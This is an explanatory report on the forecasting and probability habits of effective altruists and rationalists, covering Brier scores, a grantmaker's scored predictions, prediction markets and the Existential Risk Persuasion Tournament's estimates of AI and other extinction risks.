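# The reasoning habits of effective altruists and rationalists, and how outsiders see them

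## Effective altruists, rationalists and their habits of reasoning

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Rationalists are people around the website LessWrong and related blogs who try to reason with fewer errors. Many people belong to both groups. Effective altruists and rationalists attach probabilities to their beliefs, score their predictions, bet on disagreements and pay for criticism of their own views, and many see these habits as a guard against fooling themselves. Some critics suspect that the numbers make guesses look firmer than they are, and that a close-knit group can carefully score its predictions on small questions without testing its large assumptions.

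### Where the two communities came from

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the founding idea as a kind of arithmetic of charity, in which donors work out how much good each cause does per dollar and give accordingly. During the 2010s the movement spread through universities, philanthropy and online groups, and its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Part of the movement has since turned to the risks of advanced AI.

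Much of that turn is based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent that future may be worth a great deal. Many effective altruists are unpersuaded. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) described its sample as lukewarm on longtermism, mainly because of how respondents answered when asked whether they welcomed the movement's shift toward longtermist causes and whether those causes should be its main focus.

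The rationalists began with Overcoming Bias, a blog started in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, used it to publish a very long series of essays on probability, bias and belief, which readers call the Sequences. LessWrong opened in 2009 with those essays at its core. In a 2024 poll of LessWrong's readers run by volunteers, 22% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction about a boy wizard who applies scientific method to magic. Another 17% had come from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, formerly Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten.

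Effective altruism involves a moral obligation, usually to give money or devote a career to doing good. Rationalists aim to hold true beliefs and reach their goals, whatever those goals are, and rationalism does not oblige them to give to charity. In the 2024 poll, 26% of LessWrong readers called themselves members of the EA community, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the effective altruists' own survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Ten years later the share was in single digits, well below the shares for friends and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours.

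### How many they are, and who

Estimates of the size of effective altruism depend heavily on what counts as belonging. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, counts people by how much they engage with its programs. For 2025, *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) gives about 58,000 people exploring the ideas, 10,000 actively engaged, 4,900 starting to take substantial action, and roughly 2,700 in jobs that the Centre rates as high-impact. The first group is broad, since viewing three pages of the movement's website is enough to be counted in it.

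An older estimate, made by a different method, comes from *EA Survey 2019* by Rethink Priorities, an organisation within the movement. It compared the number of survey respondents from several groups, such as active forum users and regular attenders of local meetings, with the known size of those groups. The survey seemed to have reached about 40% of the people in them. Since 926 respondents were highly engaged, the whole highly engaged population was estimated at 926 ÷ 0.4, or about 2,315. Adding moderately engaged people brought the estimate to roughly 6,500, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000. *EA Survey 2019* notes that even the high figure only matches a week's attendance at a mid-ranking megachurch.

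Nobody has a comparable estimate for rationalists. Only 279 people answered the 2024 LessWrong poll. Many more, 5,975, answered the survey of Alexander's readers reported in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, but only about 13% identified outright as rationalists, and another 44% chose "sorta".

The latest EA community survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Of these, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women. Their average age was 32.4, and three quarters identified as White. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% identified as libertarian. Among those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. Rethink Priorities ran the survey, though Nolan and Forlini credit it to the EA Forum, which published the results. The percentages describe only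 the people who answered, and less engaged members of the community were probably less likely to do so.

LessWrong's readers are about the same age (a mean of 32 in the 2024 poll) and far more male, at 92% by sex at birth. More than half work or study in computing. They lean less to the left, with 36% choosing "liberal" and 27.5% "libertarian", though the two surveys offered different labels. For comparison, American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey had an average age of 50, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. People this alike in age, schooling and work are likely to share blind spots, so they have a practical reason to want a way to catch errors that does not depend on everyone's good sense.

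### Putting numbers on beliefs

Most of these habits start from a credence, which is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0% to 100%. A rationalist writes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, where another writer would say that it will probably pass. A reader who puts the chance at 40% can then see that they disagree, and both can later check their estimates against the outcome. If the writer had said "probably", they might have thought they agreed. However, a 70% based on months of research looks the same as a 70% based on a hunch.

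Authors use epistemic status notes at the start of a text to tell readers how sure they are and why. One LessWrong commenter, before casting doubt on a survey's results, warned that the comment was speculation based on a vague memory and a quick skim, typed in haste on a phone. Such a note makes the writer less authoritative but helps readers avoid giving the comment too much weight. Writers can also use these notes to excuse careless work, and readers have no way to prevent this.

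Effective altruists and rationalists use credences to calculate expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one grant will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a 5% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. Their expected values are 10 lives and 50 lives, so the second grant looks better. But if its true chance of success is 0.5%, its expected value is only 5 lives. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance when an event has no precedent, and much of the argument over longtermism is about how far to trust expected values calculated by multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous value.

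Betting gives anyone who stated a probability for show a reason to revise it. Suppose Ana gives an event an 80% chance and Ben gives it 40%. Ben sells Ana a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens. Ana expects to get back 80 cents on average and Ben expects to pay out 40, so each expects to gain 20 cents. One result is weak evidence about whose estimate was better, so betting is more useful when repeated. In a prediction market, many people trade such contracts, and observers can read the price as a probability. Markets can also use play money and cover less serious subjects. In Manifold's *In 2025, what percentage of EAs are non-male?*, traders bet play money on the movement's demographics, and the market's creator settled on 31%, the figure from the 2024 survey.

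### Calibration and the Brier score

Someone is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match results, so that claims they give 80% come true about 80% of the time. Forecasters mostly grade this with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer every time.

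Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the two that don't happen adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. Other forecasters who each gave one fixed probability to all ten events would have scored as follows.

| Stated probability | Penalty for each of the 8 events that happened | Penalty for each of the 2 that did not | Brier score |
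|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.1825 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If eight of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 95% chance scores better on those eight than one who said 80%, and so looks sharper most of the time. But under the Brier score, the gain on each success is only 0.0375, while the extra loss on each failure is 0.2625, seven times as much. The two failures therefore outweigh the eight successes. Overconfidence does more harm than it seems to, because the losses are rare but large.

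The table also shows that this rule penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally when they are the same size. Forecasts of 65% and 95% are both 15 points from the true probability of 80%, and the penalty for miscalibration is the square of that distance (0.15² = 0.0225, the difference between 0.1825 and 0.16). The main alternative, a logarithmic score, penalizes overconfidence more heavily and sets no upper limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong.

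Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. A forecaster who gives ten events an 80% chance each, and sees eight of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but may have had no idea which two would fail. Someone who did know could have achieved a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.2 would be very poor for predicting whether the sun will rise but excellent for a set of near coin-flips, so comparing two groups makes sense only when they answered the same questions, or at least equally hard ones.

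The rationalists' own polls offer only modest evidence that their habits improve their probability estimates. In the 2024 poll, LessWrong readers guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo and then gave the probability that their guess was within 10% of the truth. Their average confidence was about 20%, so if the 240 respondents had been well calibrated, nearly 50 of the guesses would have been that close. None were, though this was only one question, and the organiser admitted it was badly chosen. The 2023 poll was a better test. The 80 readers who answered all six of its probability questions had an average score of 0.213, where lower is better. Those who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, and while the worst scorer had read nearly all of them, the best had read less than a quarter. Readers with more than five years in the community did slightly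 better, at 0.202, but the groups were small and nobody gave the same questions to outsiders.

### Keeping score in public

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, also runs a yearly contest with the forecasting site Metaculus that scores entrants' predictions. Its post *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered a $10,000 prize pool for questions on politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Only forecasts standing on 17 January counted, so entrants could not gain an advantage by waiting for later news. The previous round had 2,975 participants. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* announced that Peter Wildeford, a leader at Rethink Priorities, had won it.

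Forecasters who score their predictions sometimes publish their mistakes too. A contestant who blogs at Entropic Thoughts subtracted the crowd's Brier score from his own on each question, picked out the four where he had done markedly worse, and tried to work out why, which the scores alone could not show. On Argentina's poverty rate, he decided that he had answered the wrong question. He had asked himself whether living standards change much within a year, which they rarely do, instead of whether the poverty index can jump between readings, which it can.

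Organisations do this too. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists where some of its members ranked among 413 people who had predicted AI progress in 2025 (10th, 16th and 41st). It also names the benchmarks on which they did worst, in each case by expecting faster progress than occurred. The ranks cover only staff who agreed to have their names published, so anyone who did badly could have opted out.

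Steelmanning, the rationalist term for the reverse of attacking a straw man, means restating an opponent's best case in a form its supporters would accept before answering it. An effective altruist who wants to move money from a local food bank to malaria nets might first grant that donors can see what the food bank does, that it holds a neighbourhood together, and that distant programs can fail without donors noticing. The danger is that the writer may answer an improved argument that the opponent never held instead of the real one.

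Rewarding criticism is the most direct of these habits. Organisations in the movement have paid people to criticise their views, most visibly through a 2022 contest with cash prizes. Others want to automate part of this work. Brooks and colleagues collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025, partly to test whether AI could grade the reasoning in them. Both approaches depend heavily on who sets the standard, because a movement that picks the judges may reward the objections it already finds agreeable.

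### Rare, useful, or merely odd

How common a habit is does not determine how useful it is. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts half a century before LessWrong existed, so finding out whether effective altruists and rationalists are unusual requires comparing them with other people who make judgments for a living. Such a comparison is possible because one of the movement's large grantmakers scores its own predictions.

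Whether the habits work is harder to settle, partly because "work" has two meanings. It may mean that members forecast more accurately, or that they escape insularity, which is reliance on one's own group for ideas, checking, jobs and money, so that outside correction arrives late or not at all. Members can forecast well and still be insular. People can score a forecast only when the question has a clear answer within a reasonable time, and many of the beliefs that guide the movement's spending, about the far future or the moral weight of animals, concern questions with no such answer. A community could therefore be very well calibrated on elections and still share mistaken beliefs about what matters.

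Outsiders include the general public, most of whom know little about effective altruism; scholars who study the movement or dispute its arguments; journalists, who supply much of what other people hear about it; and government officials, some of whom began attacking it by name in 2026. A stated 10% chance of disaster may strike one reader as candour about uncertainty and another as a prophecy made to look precise. One group's reaction is poor evidence of another's. A philosopher who objects to expected-value reasoning has usually read the papers, while a survey respondent may be reacting to a two-line description, and an official's hostility may have more to do with AI regulation than with the accuracy of anyone's forecasts.

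## A grantmaker that scores its own predictions, compared with other professions

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest grantmaker linked to effective altruism. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Many of its grants depend on guesses about people and projects, such as whether a new charity can hire the staff it needs. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that the organisation relied crucially on such uncertain, subjective judgments. Earlier in 2016, its staff had begun to record some of them as numerical probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the purpose was to make explicit the predictions implicit in a funding decision, so that staff could later check their accuracy.

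### From grant proposal to score

A staff member who wants to fund a project writes an internal case for it, including doubts and practical details. The form has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and preferably an exact date, and includes advice to reread the case for hopes or worries that could become predictions. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted three to eight predictions per write-up, or roughly one for every $1 million granted.

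Once the organisation approves a grant, the predictions go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator usually marks the predictions true or false while finding out how the project went. Otherwise, the investigator is supposed to mark them when they come due. Investigators and their teams can then see charts comparing their stated probabilities with the results.

The person who made a prediction usually scores it too, because the investigator knows the grantee best and the details are often too obscure for anyone else to check. But Prieto concedes that staff may unconsciously pick easy questions, or settle ambiguous ones in their own favour. Some forecasters can also influence the outcome. One prediction gave an 80% chance that the grantmaker would want to renew a grant, which is partly up to the investigator.

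### What the scores show

By 16 March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Came true | 382 |
| Proved false | 361 |
| Due, but marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due, but still without a score | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

The 743 predictions marked true or false had an average Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better. About half of the predicted events happened, so someone who answered 50% every time would have scored about 0.25. The staff did 13% better than that.

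Statisticians can split a Brier score into parts, which helps to explain this modest result. They start from the score that a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency (here 0.25), add a penalty for miscalibration, and subtract a credit for resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Prieto put the staff's resolution at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. That leaves a miscalibration penalty of only about 0.004:

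0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037 = 0.217

The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, but they did not separate successes from failures very well. Most took seconds or minutes to make. A colleague of Prieto's suggested that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, whereas telling likely successes from likely failures takes research.

Staff were worst calibrated on their boldest predictions. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these, so "slightly more than half" presumably means five. The sample is small, but if each event had really had a 95% chance, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. At the low end, predictions averaging 6% came true 12% of the time. Both errors are overconfidence, and both are in the kind of forecast a grantmaker would most like to rely on.

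The missing scores are a bigger problem. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 602 (45%) had no true-or-false result. Many belonged to active grants whose investigators were waiting for a renewal, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. If those 602 scored no better than 50% guesses, the overall Brier score would worsen from 0.217 to about 0.232, and the staff's small advantage over guessing would shrink by nearly half.

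The record also covers mostly the near future. About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. Surprisingly, the longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but Prieto suspects that staff attempted long-range forecasts only where the question looked manageable. This isn't evidence that anyone can forecast the distant future that concerns longtermists.

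Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a newer analysis, although its grantmakers still make predictions. The nearest thing to an update comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examined 198 forecasts that had results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's errors also leaned toward overconfidence, since events its researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of them came true.

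GiveWell found that it learned more from the forecasts it couldn't score than from the scores themselves. In 2022 its researchers gave a 60% chance that their best estimate of a water-treatment program's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. They couldn't score this forecast because they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate by then. They also noticed that they and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

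### Forecasters in other professions

Weather forecasters have scored themselves for much longer, and under better conditions. The US National Weather Service has given the public the chance of rain since the mid-1960s. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters were very well calibrated. The forecasters answered much the same question every day and learned the result by the next, and a rain gauge gives the same reading whoever made the forecast. A grant investigator gets a few results a year, on questions that rarely repeat, and personally judges whether each prediction came true.

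Intelligence analysts face questions more like a grantmaker's, and they have worried about vague language since the early Cold War. In 1951 US analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office for much of the 1950s and 1960s, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A directive for US intelligence agencies now defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Under the same directive, analysts should distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in their evidence, as rationalists often do in epistemic status notes.

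The American directive standardises the language but does not require agencies to give each analyst a Brier score. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study that scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. The grantmaker was overconfident, but the analysts' questions were different and may have been easier.

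The American government did pay for scoring on a large scale. From 2011 to 2015 its intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them brief training in probability, put some in teams, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. The project called its top 2% "superforecasters".

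In their first year, volunteers with no training had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217. The crowd on Metaculus averaged 0.150 in 2022. Prieto offers both figures only as rough comparisons, because the questions differed and those forecasters could revise their answers as news came in, while grant investigators forecast only once. Still, these figures are no evidence that people in effective altruism forecast better than other people who try to.

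### What effective altruists borrowed and what they added

Most of the method came from outside effective altruism and rationalism. Meteorologists developed the Brier score, and Open Philanthropy credits Tetlock with showing that forecasts improve when organisers select good forecasters, train them and combine their answers. Prediction markets came largely from economists. The University of Iowa opened a small real-money election market in 1988, two decades before LessWrong.

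The movement's own contribution is to use these methods where hardly anyone else expects a number. Foundations often evaluate their grants afterwards, but far fewer ask the staff who recommend grants for probabilities and then publish how often they were wrong. 80,000 Hours draws on forecasts of AI progress in its career advice. People in the movement also make predictions in ordinary conversation, and GiveWell's staff ran a forecasting tournament among themselves with questions on elections, the Olympics and which celebrity couples would still be together at the end of the year.

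It is harder to know whether this makes people think differently. One commenter on a 2026 EA Forum post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, said they had worked in three offices. They thought prediction markets in two of them had clearly led people to forecast more and had affected which projects they chose. This is one person's impression, but it concerns behaviour, which a Brier score does not measure.

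### Prediction markets become a mass business

While effective altruists were mostly betting play money or small sums, prediction markets grew into a large industry. The two largest are Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, which began as a cryptocurrency site. Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) puts their combined monthly trading at $1.9 billion in May 2025, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. Sports drove most of the rise between May and July 2026. For October 2026, Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the crypto arm of the venture capital firm a16z. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

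Elections are now a small part of these markets' business, though they are the subject defenders most often cite when they say that prices inform the public. People traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). That is about a twentieth of what the two markets handled in July alone. The 2024 elections drew $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidential race.

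Most Americans have little to do with prediction markets. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* reports on an Ipsos poll of 2,363 adults from February and March 2026, in which 42% had never heard of these markets and only 3% had used Kalshi in the previous six months. When asked what trading on them resembled, 61% said it was closer to gambling, 8% said it was closer to investing, and 18% said it was a mix (Axios' *Prediction markets more like gambling than investing, Americans say* (2026) has the same figures).

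Other polls lean the same way, but their numbers vary with the question and sometimes with who paid for it.

- In April 2026, 45% of US adults thought that the markets did more harm than benefit, 17% thought the reverse, and 38% were unsure (Verasight's *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026)).
- In a June survey for a charity that works on problem gambling, 45% compared the markets to gambling and 27% to investing (National Council on Problem Gambling's *National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections* (2026)).
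- In October, 60% opposed betting on elections, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in ReadWrite's *Election Betting Poll Shows US Opposition* (2026).
- In November, 82% wanted regulators to treat the markets as gambling. Evans (2026), in *8 out of 10 Americans want prediction market regulated as gambling*, reports this figure from the casino industry's trade association, whose members compete with the markets.

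The polls show that Americans distrust prediction markets as a business, but none of the questions was about whether people believe the prices. Someone can think of betting on horses as gambling and still take the bookmaker's odds as a good guide to which horse is likely to win. Americans who distrust prediction markets might still learn something from a headline giving a candidate a 70% chance of winning.

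Some rationalists think the public has already benefited. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, one reader recalled that prominent outlets had given Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning in 2016. The reader argued that election odds in the press have since become more reasonable, largely because journalists now cite prediction markets. That may be part of the reason, but the embarrassment of 2016 also gave election modellers good reason to allow for bigger polling errors.

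### Has forecasting changed enough decisions?

Open Philanthropy had made grants for forecasting since 2015, and in early 2024 it made forecasting a separate grantmaking area with two full-time staff (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). A commenter on the forum version of the announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, called the forecasting platforms Open Philanthropy had already funded underwhelming for their cost, at least judging by their publicly visible results.

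The 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* makes the case against funding much more bluntly. Its author had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had won tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets, so had more to gain from forecasting's prestige than most critics. The post estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author argues that this much money should have produced clear results, as it has for malaria nets and campaigns to get hens out of cages. Instead, the author says, donors paid for platforms and tools in the hope that somebody would find a use for them. The author also argues that if forecasts were valuable in themselves, more of the money would have gone to people forecasting important questions.

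The author's explanation is that forecasting became part of the culture because it is fun, lets people be right when others are wrong, and feels like work. In the author's view, moving a market from 57% to 53% on some AI question is closer to playing a board game, though it can seem like a service to the world.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded and which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants, replied and acknowledged having an obvious interest in the matter. According to the reply, the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential. In the one public example, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had suggested that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks, and the institute was told that this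 helped prompt Coefficient Giving to pay for better ones. The chief executive also argued that the institute should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure, and admitted that the effect so far had been "far from the dream".

Critics in the thread found this hard to assess. One noted that the defence rested almost entirely on claims about AI, and concluded that forecasting should have to compete with other spending on AI safety. The same commenter pointed out that influencing a decision does not necessarily improve it. I think this is the weak point in the institute's reply, because a confidential list of officials who listened would not show that they chose better.

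Several people who forecast for a living took positions in between. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, agreed that enthusiasm for forecasting had outrun the evidence but thought it too early to call the money wasted. This commenter saw little point in paying for more precision, since no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, and thought the benefit came from the process, in which people have to ask answerable questions and find out where they disagree. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, corrected the post's claim that the Centre had received millions in funding. Most of its income came from clients, including AI companies, and it was advising a British minister's team. The representative thought donors had overspent on platforms and research and neglected helping people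 use forecasts.

The clearest example from outside AI came from a researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results. Social scientists can use these forecasts to decide how many participants a study needs. In the researcher's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and as few as five forecasts gave much of the benefit. The post's author had suggested asking three smart people instead. The researcher replied that this is also forecasting, and that people know how well it works because somebody paid for the research.

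Other commenters worried about harm. One described Kalshi as a back door to legal sports gambling in every US state and found it strange that effective altruists work to reduce the damage from tobacco and alcohol but seem indifferent to gambling.

Coefficient Giving had already announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. According to one commenter, the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, less than 2% of the organisation's total giving. It closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Forecasting projects may therefore face the direct competition that the critics wanted.

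The grantmaker's scores measure how often its predictions came true, but not whether a prediction led anyone to approve, enlarge or refuse a grant, so they cannot settle the argument. A better test would give forecasts to some decision-makers, chosen at random, and withhold them from others. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform knew of no such trial and is planning one.

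## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast the same catastrophes and paid them to persuade one another. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, but few of the superforecasters did. Effective altruists and superforecasters share the habit of stating probabilities and scoring them, so the tournament offers a rough check on whether this habit alone leads people to fear human extinction. If it does, skilled forecasters outside the movement should fear extinction about as much as those inside it.

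Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, described the tournament's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which gave his own estimates of the risks, including a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Many people cited these numbers, though they came from one philosopher. Karger and Philip Tetlock could find no survey of a large group that covered all the main risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a new kind of tournament that would address these questions while still holding forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy. The organisers then spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk"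 for everything from annoyance to extinction.

### Who took part

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who helped write up some of the results. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting elections, prices and protests, mostly less than two years ahead, so their records are weak evidence of how well they can forecast events in 2100.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample because it consists of experts willing to spend four months on the project.

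Many of the experts had links to effective altruism. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a reader quoted the full report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Going to one meetup is a weak tie, but the difference between the groups is large.

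### Four stages and several rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022.

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their numbers.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

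Everyone forecast the chances of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. They also had to explain their reasoning, and together wrote more than five million words.

For the short-term questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula (like the Brier score) that gives people the best expected result when they state what they believe. This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because few people care about a small payment that far away and nobody could collect it if humanity went extinct.

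The organisers therefore paid participants for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. One third earned nothing for accuracy, one third earned money for being right, and one third earned money for matching a group of superforecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. But on a question about 2100, the same reward may only encourage people to guess the prevailing opinion. The organisers also asked participants for their own forecasts, without a reward, and the tournament's main figures come from those answers.

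There was a reward for persuasion too. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each subject.

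| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. In an expected-value calculation, a program that removed this risk would therefore be worth about eight times as much using the experts' estimate as using the superforecasters'. A government that acted only on risks above 5% would not act on either group's extinction estimate, but it would act on the experts' 12% estimate for an AI catastrophe.

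The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed more about its effects on the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

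Both groups estimated probabilities using the same rules and definitions, but reached very different numbers. So habits such as stating credences and expecting to be scored do not by themselves make people think extinction is likely, and they did not bring the two groups to agreement.

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. The organisers then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, both more than half a million times lower. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. These respondents seem to have meant "very unlikely" and taken a number from the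 list to express it. The organisers did not run this experiment on the experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could still change a 3% forecast a great deal.

### Four months of argument

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio changed less: the experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at first and about 8 times at the end.

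Karger hesitates to credit even this to the debate. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured some experts. Another commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much, but considers the dropouts a serious problem for measuring persuasion.

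Karger, who followed the debate as it happened, found some exchanges excellent and compared others to an argument between two ten-year-olds. In one typical unproductive exchange, an expert relied on Ord's estimate and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. Participants commenting on the announcement recalled hasty notes from teammates they knew only by username, and feedback that came after they had forgotten their own reasoning. Under these conditions, people might fail to agree simply because they never properly heard the other side.

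### The search for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tested that possibility in a follow-up study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

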